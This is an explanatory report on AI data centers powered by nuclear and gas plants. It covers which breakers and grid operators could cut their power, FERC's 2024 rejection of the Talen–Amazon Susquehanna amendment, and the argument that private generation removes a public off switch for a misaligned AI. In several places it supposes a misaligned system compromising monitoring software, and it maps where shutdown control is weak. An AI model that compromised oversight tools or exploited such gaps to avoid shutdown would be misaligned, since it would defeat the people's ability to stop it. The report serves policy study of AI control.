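# Data centers powered directly by nuclear and gas plants, and who can switch them off

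## How a data center is wired to a power plant and who can switch it off

Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the largest ones built for AI draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city. Most take that power from the public grid, the shared network of lines that links power plants to users. Some developers instead put the data center beside a nuclear or gas plant and run a private connection between the two. The industry calls such a data center a co-located load, meaning a large electricity user connected on the power plant's side of the point where the plant joins the grid.

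Cutting a data center's electricity appeals as a last resort for stopping a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It does not rely on software that the system might have compromised. Who could cut the power may depend on whether the data center sits beside its own plant. In an interview quoted in The Daily Wire's *Musk*, Elon Musk suggested that governments should have a plan for cutting power to AI servers in case ordinary controls, such as administrator passwords, stopped working. However, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) noted that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

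### Who runs the grid

A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region. PJM, the most important one for this report, covers 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. It owns no power lines, but its dispatchers tell plants how much to generate and tell the owners of the lines how to run them.

Transmission owners are utilities, such as PPL in Pennsylvania, that own the high-voltage lines, the substations where lines meet, and most of the circuit breakers there. A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt a heavy current. It opens automatically when sensors detect a fault, or when somebody in a control room sends the command. When PJM wants a breaker opened, it instructs the transmission owner, whose staff open it.

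The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. It approves the terms on which PJM provides service, but doesn't operate any breakers. It also has some control over individual plants through the interconnection service agreement, the contract among the grid operator, plant and transmission owner that sets the terms of the plant's connection. In its guidance on co-located load, PJM (2024) told developers that supply could not begin until FERC had accepted any necessary change to that contract. State commissions regulate retail sales, meaning sales to final users, and the utilities that make them.

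When a plant sells power to the data center next door, it is unclear whether federal or state regulators have jurisdiction. The Organization of PJM States (2024), which represents the state commissions, asked FERC to confirm that these are retail sales under state jurisdiction. When FERC ordered PJM to write rules for co-location in December 2025, it declined to settle who has jurisdiction over connecting such retail loads. However, FERC considers parts of the process of connecting large loads to the transmission system to be under its exclusive jurisdiction, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*.

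### Four ways to supply a data center

The table lists the breakers that can stand between a generator and a server. Their names and owners vary by site, so a site's contracts are a better guide than any general rule.

| Breaker | Usual owner | Who may order it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Generator breaker, between the generator and the plant's switchyard | Plant owner | Plant staff; on a grid-connected plant, also the grid operator in an emergency |
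| Interconnection breaker, where the plant joins the grid | Transmission owner or plant owner | Its owner; the grid operator, by instructing the owner |
| Line breakers, at the ends of transmission lines and inside substations | Transmission owner | Transmission owner; grid operator |
| Service breaker, on the line from a grid substation to the data center | Transmission owner or local utility | Its owner; grid operator, by way of the transmission owner |
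| Plant-side feeder breaker, on a private line from plant to data center | Plant owner or data center owner | The two companies, under their contract |
| Main breaker, and the smaller breakers behind it down to each rack of servers | Data center owner | Data center staff |

With ordinary grid supply, many plants feed the network together. Current leaves each generator through its generator breaker, passes a transformer that raises the voltage, and enters the grid through the interconnection breaker. It crosses the transmission system by way of the line breakers, reaches the substation nearest the data center, and leaves through the service breaker. Then come the data center's main breaker, transformers that lower the voltage, a switch that selects between the grid and the site's backup generators, a set of batteries, and the small breakers in front of the servers. Opening one plant's generator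 breaker does nothing to the data center, because the other plants make up the loss. Opening the service breaker ends the grid supply at once. (Large sites often have two or more incoming lines, in which case somebody has to open a breaker on each.)

With front-of-the-meter supply from a neighboring plant, the difference is mainly contractual. The data center pays the plant for power, but the plant delivers to the public grid and the data center draws from it, perhaps at the same substation. The current passes through the generator breaker, the interconnection breaker, the transmission owner's breakers inside the substation, the service breaker, and then the data center's main breaker and the smaller ones behind it. If the plant shuts down, the servers run on power from elsewhere on the grid. If the transmission owner opens the service breaker, the data center loses its supply and the plant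 keeps selling to other customers. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) calls large loads of this kind "electrically proximate," meaning they are so close to the plant, for instance no more than two substations away, that the effect on the rest of the system is nearly the same as if the two shared a substation.

Most of the argument is about behind-the-meter supply from a synchronized plant, the arrangement Talen and Amazon first used at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Current flows through the generator breaker to the plant's switchyard, where the path splits. One branch runs through the plant-side feeder breaker to the data center's main breaker and on to the racks. The other runs through the interconnection breaker to the grid. The supply is called behind-the-meter because the data center's share never passes through the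 meter at the plant's connection to the grid. The plant is still synchronized, meaning it has a live physical connection to the grid and runs electrically in step with it. PJM concluded that the data center is therefore also synchronized whenever it consumes power, and that it benefits from the services that keep the grid stable.

The exact border between public and private equipment is in some dispute. PJM's 2024 definition placed co-located load on the customer's side of the point of interconnection. According to FERC (2026), PJM later asked to use the "point of change in ownership" instead, because the transmission owner may own some of the equipment between the plant and the grid proper. PJM thought co-located load should not connect to that equipment.

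On either definition, the transmission owner has no breaker that cuts off the data center alone. It can open the interconnection breaker, but that disconnects both the plant and the data center from the grid and leaves them connected to each other. Whether the servers then lose power depends on whether the plant can run islanded, meaning without a live connection to the grid. The plant-side feeder breaker would isolate the data center alone, but private companies own it.

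There is also an indirect way to switch off a data center, through its generator. PJM's *Co-located Load Guidance* (2024) gives the example of an 800 MW generator that sends 300 MW to a data center and 500 MW to the grid. If the generator suddenly fails, the data center would by default start drawing its 300 MW from the grid, which nobody had planned for. PJM's remedy is protective equipment that trips the load along with the generator, so that both drop to zero. PJM can also order plants that have committed capacity to the region to shut down in an emergency. A grid operator could therefore, on some sites, cut off a data center's normal supply by ordering the plant to shut down.

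That works only where the data center has no right to draw from the grid. PJM's 2024 guidance made each co-located load choose between buying firm transmission service, which made it an ordinary grid customer, and going without and installing the protective equipment. FERC has since replaced that choice with a wider set of services. The Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) lists full network service, with an interruptible version for customers still waiting for grid upgrades, and two "contract demand" services, one firm and one non-firm, for loads that can limit how much they draw. The operator may interrupt non-firm service when the system is short of power. So if a data center lost its generator, its type of service would determine whether it could draw all the power it wanted, a fixed amount, or only what the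 grid could spare.

Power from an off-grid plant takes the shortest path, passing through the generator breaker, private switchyard, plant-side feeder breaker and main breaker to the racks. The plant may be on the same site or nearby, connected by a private line. There is no interconnection or service breaker for a grid operator or transmission owner to open. Plant staff and data center staff can still cut the power, each at their own end. Troutman's *Off-Grid Data Centers* notes that some developers have considered a limited grid connection for emergency backup. A site that builds one is no longer strictly off-grid, and someone outside the site may control a breaker, though only on the backup supply.

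### Load shedding

Grid operators already order some customers cut off occasionally, for reasons unrelated to AI. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal 60 cycles per second. If it falls far enough (to 57.5 cycles per second, according to the grid operator PJM), generators disconnect to avoid damage. Each lost generator worsens the shortage, which can black out the whole region, possibly for a long time. Operators have the power to cut off some users, called load shedding, so that they can prevent this.

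Relays shed some load automatically by opening breakers on selected circuits when the frequency drops. The rest is shed on instruction. In its emergency manual, PJM (2026) treats manual load shedding as a last resort, after dispatchers have called up emergency generation, asked customers with reduction contracts to use less, and usually lowered the voltage. PJM calculates how many megawatts each zone that is short of power must drop. The transmission owners then have five minutes to shed at least that much, and they keep it off until PJM cancels the order. In a rotating outage, each group of customers loses power for between 15 minutes and an hour before the utility moves on to another group.

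PJM normally orders a cut of a certain amount of power in an area rather than to a particular customer, and the transmission owner picks which circuits to disconnect. *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*, from MRO, the reliability body for part of the central United States and Canada, describes control-room software that shows operators the load on each circuit in the shedding plan and lets them carry out the cut. Many transmission owners cut power at high-voltage lines, where a very large data center would connect. The plans must prioritize hospitals, police, emergency call centers, gas pipelines and the power supply of generating stations. PJM's priority list also includes telecommunication facilities, but not data centers as such.

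A grid-supplied data center can physically be cut off within minutes, and utilities keep plans for doing so, but the authority to do it is narrower. PJM may direct its members as necessary to end an emergency, but the emergencies in the load-shedding procedure are power shortages and overloaded equipment, which do not include a misaligned AI system running on a healthy grid.

### Curtailing, disconnecting and stopping the computing

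People who discuss "turning off" a data center often run together three different events.

Curtailment is an instruction or agreement to draw less power from the grid. If a data center is drawing 300 MW and the grid operator needs 200 MW back, the data center can start 200 MW of its own generators and keep every server running. PJM's newest emergency procedure works this way. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, in extreme conditions PJM may request an order from the US Department of Energy that allows data centers to run their backup generators, and large loads must then be ready to switch over within 15 minutes. The procedure is meant to spare households an outage, not to interrupt computing.

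PJM acknowledged that it could not curtail power to data centers by itself and would need the cooperation of others, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that included curtailing large loads that lacked matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reported that FERC found the curtailment rules intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

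Opening a breaker disconnects a data center from the power flowing through it, but the data center may still have other sources. Batteries run the servers until backup generators start, and the data center can then run until the generators' fuel runs out.

Stopping the computing means that the processors no longer run the AI system. Cutting off every source of electricity does this in one building, but staff can also do it with the power on, by halting the programs or switching off the machines. Even after a building loses power, copies of the system may still be running elsewhere. Musk proposed disconnection in the hope of stopping the computing. The grid's own procedures are mostly for curtailment, and they work well partly because they don't interrupt the computing.

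### Why developers want a plant next door

Developers build beside power plants mainly to save time, and none of their usual reasons has to do with escaping an off switch. A large new user often has to wait for the transmission owner to build lines and substations, sometimes for five years or more, according to Enchanted Rock's *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand*. Enchanted Rock sells on-site generation, so it benefits if the wait sounds long, but others describe the same bottleneck. Maura Yates, who runs an electricity services company, told Troutman that demand for off-grid projects was rising because the queue for grid connections is congested. In a forecast cited by FERC, PJM projected that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW of that growth.

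An existing plant already has generators and power lines. A data center that takes power on the plant's side of the grid connection may need fewer new lines, since its supply does not have to cross the grid. By November 2024, developers had asked PJM to study nearly 8.5 GW of such loads at existing plants (Bresler, 2024, *Statement of Stu Bresler for FERC Technical Conference on Co-located Load*). Co-location may also reduce a data center's transmission charges, and other customers object to this. FERC commissioner Judy Chang warned in June 2026 that data centers taking little or no transmission service could leave everyone else paying more for the grid.

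If data centers connect directly to power plants mainly to avoid the wait for a grid connection, a faster queue would give them less reason to do so. In November 2026, PJM proposed studying large loads and new plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Few developers seem to want to stay off the grid for its own sake. Peter Perri, an investor in AI data centers, told Troutman that a single coal or gas plant is available about 90% of the time, while data center operators want 99.999%. That would cut the time without power from about five weeks a year to about five minutes. Spare generators can close much of the gap, but the grid costs less, and Perri expects data centers that start on private power to want a grid connection in the long run. The connection would give the transmission owner a breaker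 at the site, but the data center would already have generators that can run it without the grid.

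## The Talen–Amazon arrangement at Susquehanna and FERC's 2024 rejection

The Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, has two 1,260 MW reactors, for a total of 2,520 MW. Its majority owner is Talen Energy, a Houston power producer. PJM operates the surrounding grid, and PPL owns the lines. Talen's plan to supply a growing data center from behind the meter led to the best-known federal decision on co-location. Most of the public detail about the plan comes from FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024).

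### How the data center grew

In April 2021 PJM filed with FERC an agreement to study what would happen to the grid if Talen connected both reactors to large data centers. In early 2023 PJM, PPL and the Talen company that holds the plant's contracts signed an amended interconnection service agreement (ISA). It allowed up to 150 MW of load behind each reactor, or 300 MW in total. Nobody objected, and FERC's staff accepted it by letter that March, without a vote by the commissioners.

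The 2023 agreement required Talen to give up some of its capacity interconnection rights, which limit how much output a plant can promise to the region as dependable supply. A megawatt that goes to the data center can't also serve the grid. Talen also had to install equipment that would stop power flowing from PPL's lines to the data center and disconnect the data center if the plant's own generation failed. So before the dispute began, Talen already had a duty to cut off the data center, but only when the plant stopped supplying it.

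In March 2024 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division, bought the data center campus from a Talen affiliate for $650 million (Good, 2024). The campus had room for up to 960 MW of data centers, more than three times the 300 MW the agreement allowed. On June 3 PJM asked FERC to approve another amendment, which would raise the limit to 480 MW, about a fifth of the plant's output.

PJM had studied the increase and found that the plant could divert 480 MW without a material effect on the transmission system. Above that level, it found "generation deliverability violations," meaning roughly that the lines could not carry the region's committed generation to customers. Talen had proposed equipment that could send the data center the full 960 MW. The amendment recorded that plan but barred Talen from exceeding 480 MW until someone resolved the violations, probably by upgrading the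 grid.

### The terms of the amended agreement

Much of the amendment dealt with what should happen when a reactor stopped. PPL wanted to protect its lines from a sudden draw of power, which PJM's guidance was also meant to prevent.

The amendment's first safeguard was to disconnect the data center from the grid if the plant's generation failed, using a protection scheme that the amendment said Talen had already installed. Talen explained that redundant signals would open an isolation breaker, preventing the data center from receiving any power from the grid. The 2023 agreement already required this kind of protection. The amendment added duties to give PJM and PPL data on generator shutdowns and automatic trips on request, and to tell them about equipment malfunctions.

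The amendment also banned any equipment that would automatically switch the data center to the second reactor if the first one stopped. Talen had promised much of the second reactor's output to the region, so with an automatic switch, PJM could lose the first reactor's supply to the breakdown and part of the second's to Amazon at the same time.

Talen could still use the second reactor as a backup during planned outages, such as refueling, and unplanned ones, but only with PJM's advance approval. PJM would first assess whether the region could spare the power, and in some cases Talen would have to buy replacement capacity before diverting any. If PJM refused, Amazon would have to rely on its own backup generation or stop work.

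On paper, these terms would have given PJM considerable control over the data center's normal supply. If PJM used its emergency powers to shut down the first reactor, the protection scheme would disconnect the data center, and PJM could then refuse to let the second reactor take over. But the amendment would not have let PJM cut the supply because of what the computers were doing, or given it control over Amazon's own generators.

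The most disputed term described the data center as "not Network Load." Network load is demand that a customer has signed up for PJM's ordinary transmission service. PJM must include that demand when it plans the grid, and the transmission owners must try to build enough lines to serve it. In return, the customer pays a charge based on its demand in the hour when its zone uses the most power. The data center would have had neither this service nor PJM's point-to-point service, which reserves the right to move power from one place on the grid to another.

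PJM described this as a plain statement of fact. Nobody had signed the data center up for network service, so it had no right to draw power from the grid, and if the data center did so, Talen would breach the agreement. PJM said the statement left open whether the data center benefited from the grid in other ways and whether it should pay for those benefits.

Opponents thought the statement settled more than that. The utility companies Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP) argued that PJM's rules recognized only two kinds of load, and that the amendment created a third so that Amazon could avoid transmission charges. They estimated that this could shift up to $140 million a year onto other customers, a figure Talen disputed.

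PJM had a contract with Talen and PPL, but possibly none with whoever operated the equipment on Amazon's side. A less-noticed term in the amendment required Talen to supply contact details for that operator and made Talen responsible for curing any breach, whoever had caused it. PJM would normally have to go through Talen to get something done at the data center.

### The vote of November 1, 2024

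FERC had to decide whether nonstandard terms in Susquehanna's interconnection contract were necessary, a much narrower question than whether data centers should connect to nuclear plants. FERC requires grid operators to use a standard contract, partly so that they can't favor some generators over others. An operator that wants different terms for one plant has to show that they are necessary, not just as good as the standard ones or better. FERC has accepted such terms in a small number of cases with specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors.

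In August 2024 FERC's staff wrote to PJM asking why each non-standard term was necessary. PJM answered that the arrangement was the first of its kind between an existing nuclear plant and a large data center, and that it had written the terms to fit the circumstances at Susquehanna.

By then the case had drawn in much of the industry. PPL supported the amendment, as did the plant owners Constellation, Vistra and Calpine. Exelon and AEP wanted FERC to hold a hearing on the facts or reject the amendment. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the region's power markets for abuses, also opposed it. Some state regulators and electric cooperatives asked for a hearing. Most of the companies had money at stake. Constellation and Vistra, for example, own nuclear plants that could make similar deals. Constellation accused the opponents of wanting to build more transmission, whose cost utilities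 can recover from their customers.

FERC rejected the amendment by two votes to one. Commissioners Mark Christie and Lindsay See formed the majority, and Chairman Willie Phillips dissented. The other two commissioners, David Rosner and Judy Chang, did not participate.

PJM had told FERC that the terms were specific to Susquehanna, but several of them closely followed PJM's general guidance on co-located loads. Other developers also wanted to put large loads beside existing plants. To the majority, this suggested that the terms met a general need and were not necessary for this one connection.

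The majority singled out several provisions, including the rules for backup from the second reactor, the rules for coordinating outages, and the "not Network Load" statement, but not the section on separating the data center when generation failed. It found that PJM had not met its burden on the provisions the majority had singled out, and rejected the whole amendment without judging the rest. The result is slightly odd, since some of the safeguards failed because they would have been useful at other plants too. But it follows from the rule that terms suited to many plants belong in PJM's general tariff, where everyone affected can argue about them.

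FERC therefore did not prohibit data centers from taking power directly from nuclear plants. It also did not decide whether this data center used the grid, or find fault with the separation equipment. The majority acknowledged that the filing left "multiple important questions unresolved."

Christie wrote separately to stress that the rejection was without prejudice, so PJM could try again with a better case. Christie had an open mind about co-location and thought even this arrangement might prove lawful. But approval would set a precedent, and if many nuclear plants followed, the effects on consumer costs and grid reliability could be very large. Christie wanted FERC to understand those effects first. FERC had held a conference on co-located loads the same day it issued the rejection.

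Chairman Phillips would have accepted the amendment and required PJM to report regularly on how the arrangement worked, including on backup supply. He argued that FERC allowed special terms for exactly this kind of first-of-its-kind connection, and that PJM could develop general rules in the meantime. He also thought the majority was discarding protections that PPL, the company whose lines were at risk, said it needed.

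AI features most prominently in the dissent, too. Phillips considered American leadership in AI a matter of national security and feared that FERC was endangering it by obstructing the power supply of data centers. Christie replied that nobody had proved this on the record of the case. The parties argued mostly about cost, reliability and jurisdiction, and neither side's case depended on whether somebody might one day need to shut the data center down because of the AI running in it. FERC wasn't trying to preserve an off switch, but its decision is sometimes useful to people interested in one because it made the breaker and contract arrangements public.

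### What the rejection left in place

The earlier agreement, with its limit of 300 MW, stayed in force, so the order did not disconnect Amazon or end the behind-the-meter supply. After the vote, Talen Energy (2024) told investors that it was disappointed but work on the campus would continue under that agreement. The limit was probably not a serious obstacle at first. When PPL applied the next year to serve a customer that matches the Amazon campus, it gave the initial load as about 120 MW.

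Opponents of the expansion thus kept the load from growing, but they also left in place an agreement with fewer protections. PPL had warned FERC that rejecting the amendment would put PPL and PJM in an untenable position on reliability. Even the market monitor, which wanted FERC to reject the amendment, accepted that it addressed reliability problems that the existing agreement did not.

FERC's rejection mainly eliminated contractual promises. The duty to separate the data center when generation failed had been in the agreement since 2023. The decision also left in place the protective equipment Talen had added after an outage in November 2023, when the data center drew grid power by mistake. Exelon and AEP pointed out that the earlier agreements had no terms on backup from the second reactor and no ban on switching to it automatically. PJM's guidance addressed both points, but FERC noted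 that the guidance was not part of PJM's tariff and that the commission had never approved it.

The amendment would have had mixed effects for anyone who wanted the power to stop the data center. It would have allowed 180 MW more load behind the meter, where PPL had no breaker that cut off the data center alone, but it would also have given PJM a clear veto over one of the data center's sources of backup power.

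### Rehearing and the court challenge

A company that wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it, a step called rehearing. FERC denied rehearing in April 2025, so the rejection stood.

The dispute also went to the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, where Talen has its headquarters. A FERC page last updated in October 2025 lists the case as a challenge to both the original order and the rehearing order. It gives no outcome, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since. The case could still affect how freely FERC can reject special terms in interconnection agreements. It matters less to the Amazon campus, because Talen and Amazon found another way to expand it.

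### The June 2025 contract

On June 11, 2025, Talen announced a new contract to sell Amazon up to 1,920 MW until 2042. That is twice the 960 MW the companies had originally planned and about three quarters of what the plant can generate. In a review of the year for shareholders, Talen valued the contract at roughly $18 billion and said the company had "solved regulatory obstacles."

It did so by moving the supply to the front of the meter. According to POWER, a trade magazine, the plant would deliver all of this power to PJM's grid and PPL would carry it to the data center. Talen would become Amazon's licensed retail supplier, essentially the company that bills it. Utility Dive reported Talen's view that this arrangement needed no approval from FERC. The data center would be a customer of the local utility and would no longer need special terms in the power plant's connection agreement.

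PPL still needed the state's permission to build the connection. In an order approving three new sets of lines beside the plant, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (2025) described a customer that took power from Susquehanna behind the meter and had asked to become network load. The commission did not name the customer, but the description fits Amazon's campus. PPL expected the customer's demand to rise from about 120 MW to about 1,440 MW by 2030. That is less than the 1,920 MW in the contract, perhaps because Amazon can use the rest at other data centers in Pennsylvania.

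The longest of the three new lines runs about 1.5 miles. Two end at substations the customer already owned, and the third ends at a new one. The project would cost about $30.2 million, of which the customer would pay $26.8 million. PPL told the commission that adding about a gigawatt of demand could lower other customers' transmission charges by around 10%, because a large new customer would help pay for the system. A year earlier, the utilities fighting the amendment had complained that the same data center would contribute nothing.

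Once the data center takes its power over PPL's lines, PPL should also be able to cut the grid supply to the campus while the reactors keep running. PPL's operators would have to open breakers on four circuits to cut off the whole site, because one of the three sets has two circuits. Shutting down the reactors would no longer stop the data center.

The state commission's order covers the new lines and changes to some existing ones, but it does not mention removing the old private feeders that run from the plant to the data center. If they stayed in working order, someone could in principle reconnect the data center to the reactors after PPL had cut it off. A front-of-the-meter contract doesn't require such a link, and PJM would have reason to object to one, but the contract alone can't show whether the link still exists.

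### Whether the switch has happened

Talen planned to make the change in spring 2026, while one of the reactors was shut down for refueling. The shutdown went ahead, and Talen's president said in early May that Unit 1 had reconnected to the grid the day before, according to the investor news site MarketBeat.

The best evidence that the data center also switched to utility service is indirect. *PPL's Advanced-Stage Data Center Pipeline Reaches 31.8GW* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported that two data centers in PPL's Pennsylvania territory began taking utility service between April and June 2026, and that PPL expected them to reach about 2 GW by 2031. The timing matches Talen's plan, and a campus growing toward 1,440 MW would account for most of that demand, but PPL did not name either site.

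The move has therefore probably begun but is unlikely to be complete. PPL scheduled the last phase of the new lines to enter service in April 2028. Until then, part of the campus could be on PPL's supply while another part still takes power from behind the meter, and anyone planning to cut off the campus would need to know which substations had changed over.

Talen no longer presents behind-the-meter supply as the best option. In September 2024 it promoted the Amazon arrangement as a unique and necessary answer to demand from data centers, according to S&P Global (2024). By August 2026 its chief executive, Mark McFarland, was telling investors that a grid-connected site supplied by existing plants and some new capacity was cheaper and more reliable than any behind-the-meter solution (Talen Energy 2026, second-quarter results). McFarland was selling that kind of supply by then, so his advice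 was not neutral, but the company had tried both arrangements.

### Later nuclear deals

Technology companies have kept buying nuclear power. In the week around the start of October 2026, Constellation, the largest nuclear operator in the United States, announced 20-year contracts with Amazon and Google. The two deals would support almost 1.1 GW of new capacity, according to Walton (2026) in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*.

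Amazon's contract with Constellation concerns the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. It will allow $3 billion of investment, add 190 MW of capacity and extend the plant's life, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Google's contract is much larger, at nearly 3.6 GW from Constellation's plants in PJM, according to Enerdata's *Google contracts 3.6 GW of power from Constellation Energy's nuclear fleet (US)* (2026). Patel's *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (2026) reports that the deal supports 890 MW of uprates (modifications that let an existing reactor produce more power) at 11 reactors.

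Both are power purchase agreements, which set who buys the output and on what terms. The power can be delivered over a private line or the grid, so readers can't tell from the headline "Amazon buys nuclear power" who can disconnect the data center. Google's deal almost certainly relies on the grid, because no single data center could be next to 11 reactors at several plants. If so, the local transmission owner or utility could cut off the grid supply to Google's data centers, as it could for any other large customer.

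The Calvert Cliffs deal is harder to judge because a purchase agreement for one plant is weaker evidence of grid delivery than a purchase spread across a fleet. The extra 190 MW could supply a data center built beside the plant, but Amazon would not need to build there to use the contract, so grid delivery seems more likely.

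## The view that private power removes a public off switch

Amazon's campus at Susquehanna is moving onto the public grid, but many other AI developers are building their own gas plants. A few people who worry about AI risk think this trend removes a way to stop a dangerous system, because private companies control the switches.

### The argument

A grid operator can cut power only to facilities supplied through equipment it directs. For an ordinary data center, that equipment is the service breaker at a grid substation.

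A data center with its own plant can run without power from a service breaker. An off-grid site has no such breaker, and at a site with both a plant and a grid connection, opening the breaker leaves the servers on if the plant can run by itself.

The decision to cut the power therefore passes to the plant's owner or the AI company. They could act quickly, perhaps more quickly than a utility, but they might not want to. *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by the infrastructure-risk firm Occam Edge, reports that Anthropic's fees for computing at SpaceX's two Colossus data centers near Memphis come to $1.25 billion a month at the full rate, or about $41 million a day. The terms that decide who bears the loss in an outage are not public. An executive weighing losses on that scale against a warning that might be false would have a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

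The company may also be badly placed to judge the danger. Its staff would rely on their own monitoring software, which a misaligned system might have compromised. If a separate company owns the plant, its operators may know nothing about the AI and be under contract to keep supplying power. A grid operator may know just as little, but it would not lose that revenue by cutting the power, and it could act if a government told it to.

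The operator may also no longer know how much power the site uses. A utility meters what it delivers, so it would notice if a customer's demand doubled, but it gets no such reading from an off-grid plant. Public disclosures are also incomplete. Occam Edge looked at 12 projects that rely mainly on on-site power and could not verify from these disclosures how much of it was running. At Colossus 2, the best documented of them, the permit describes 41 permanent turbines, but the full file, which Occam Edge obtained from Mississippi's regulators, showed the site running on 60 rented ones.

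That example also shows a limit to the secrecy, since the state had the inventory all along. Gas plants need air permits, and anyone can buy satellite images of them. But unlike a grid operator's meter, a list of turbines doesn't show how much power a site is using now, only how much it could use.

The strongest form of this view is that private power removes a legislature's option to create a public off switch from existing equipment. For grid-supplied data centers, a legislature could assign the authority to cut power and rely on breakers and control rooms already in place. For an off-grid site, it would also have to get somebody to build the means of using that authority. This argument doesn't depend on grid operators already having the authority to switch off a dangerous AI system.

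### The EA Forum post

The fullest case for using electricity in this way is *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Its starting point is that people can copy a model or smuggle chips, but can't easily hide or move a site that uses hundreds of megawatts. Such a site needs land, transformers, cooling and usually a grid connection, and public bodies already regulate much of this.

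The post proposes controls on electricity as one extra layer of defense, alongside controls on chips, cloud services and AI companies. Those other controls might fail together, for instance if an AI system compromised software that several of them rely on, but controls on electricity would probably fail for different reasons. The post says explicitly that the grid is not an AI kill switch.

Its measures begin before a data center connects to the grid. A developer asking for a very large connection might have to disclose who owns the site, who its main customers are, whether it will train or run frontier models, and whether backup generators would let it keep running if its grid power were cut. Outside auditors could check the answers. Sites that complied might get more capacity or a faster connection, and regulators could decide whether to allow a site to run islanded, or disconnected from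 the grid.

Once the site was running, its owner would report major changes, such as new chips or more private generation, and power use above the declared level would trigger an alert. The post suggests legal authority to curtail particular AI facilities in emergencies, with agreements negotiated in advance, time limits and a review afterward. It also recommends that officials find out which physical shutdown controls exist at each site, who can operate them, and whether the computers would restart automatically.

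The most useful precedent it cites is Hydro-Québec's special rate for cryptocurrency mining. The rate lets the public utility cut a customer's demand to 5% of its recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Unlike ordinary load shedding, this applies only to one kind of computing, which a utility can target if the contract identifies it in advance.

The post comes closest to this view when it discusses private generation. It warns that a grid kill switch would be much less useful if AI facilities could run without the grid. It therefore asks whether some private power projects should need an AI safety review, and whether emergency curtailment could also cover behind-the-meter plants. It leaves both questions open and recommends more study before anyone campaigns for a particular policy.

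If governments imposed strict conditions on grid connections first, developers would have another reason to build private plants, and those most eager to avoid scrutiny would probably leave the grid first. Any rules would therefore have to cover private generation from the start. A handful of states have instead exempted large off-grid electricity users from energy regulation, according to *Going Off Grid* by RAP, a group that advises energy regulators.

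The post also treats behind-the-meter and off-grid supply as much the same kind of bypass. This overlooks sites like Susquehanna, where the plant stayed synchronized with the grid under the original arrangement and PJM had some say over it. The only comment under the post is a summary that the forum's team generated automatically, so readers have not debated the distinction there.

### Who else holds this view

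Few others have made the argument. *Ulrik Horn's Shortform*, a short post, makes a related case for regulating AI through the grid. Horn, who claims expertise in the electric grid, argues that it already has "kill switches" and close ties to national security agencies. Horn also argues that governments could plausibly require such a switch at data centers to protect the grid, without mentioning AI safety, and that the rule would attract little public attention. Horn doesn't discuss what happens when a data center has its own power plant, so the post supports only the part of the view that treats the grid as a public off switch.

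Some people in energy business and policy consider less public control an advantage of private power. *Tech Companies Need a Hedge Against Worrisome Grid Politics* (Fisher, 2026), by an author at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents a private, fully off-grid energy system as an alternative to a grid connection. James Roth of Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells to data centers, told a sister publication of pv magazine that the risk of sudden shutoffs was "simply unsustainable" for operators that have promised customers constant service. He was commenting on a 2025 Texas law that allows large users to be disconnected in grid emergencies. Maura Yates, the electricity services executive who linked off-grid demand to the connection queue, also told Troutman that large companies would spend money to find a process with less regulatory intervention.

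None of them was talking about misaligned AI, and speed remains the main reason to build a private plant. But if a utility can't open a data center's breaker during a power shortage, it can't open it during an AI emergency either. Their comments are decent evidence that private power somewhat reduces public control over data centers, though Bloom has an obvious interest in making the grid sound risky.

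### How much private power exists

Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found that by October 2026 US developers had announced over 115 GW of on-site gas generation for data centers, of which only 4.9 GW was operating and 15.8 GW was under construction (Newsroom America, *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants*, 2026). Construction had not begun on more than four fifths of the announced capacity. Even so, the operating plants could produce nearly twice as much power as Susquehanna.

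Growth has been fast. Michael Thomas, who runs Cleanview, reported in *Bypassing the Grid* in June that about 2 GW was operating at four projects, and he expected around 3 GW by the end of the year. In October, Thomas (2026) reported in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Part of the increase may come from better counting, because Cleanview had just started a tracker that follows every generating unit. One of the country's largest operating plants of this kind, at West Jordan in Utah, had started up with almost no media attention.

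BloombergNEF, an energy research company, has a larger count, 165 GW of gas generation proposed alongside US data centers, but EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) cautions that this is not a forecast. A permit doesn't guarantee a running plant either. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way* that data centers in Texas hold permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas generation. One of the permitted plants, which will supply 2.6 GW to an OpenAI campus, received its permit in November, while the campus was still under construction.

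These totals overstate how much computing is outside grid operators' control. Cleanview's count includes sites that also have a grid connection, although Newsroom America's headline calls the plants off-grid. Occam Edge's 12 projects, which use on-site power as their main supply, have about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, and some of them also use the grid. Sites with no grid connection are probably a modest share of the market, and Latitude Media's *Developers say off-grid data centers won't be a huge part* reports that developers expect the same.

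### Four gas-powered sites

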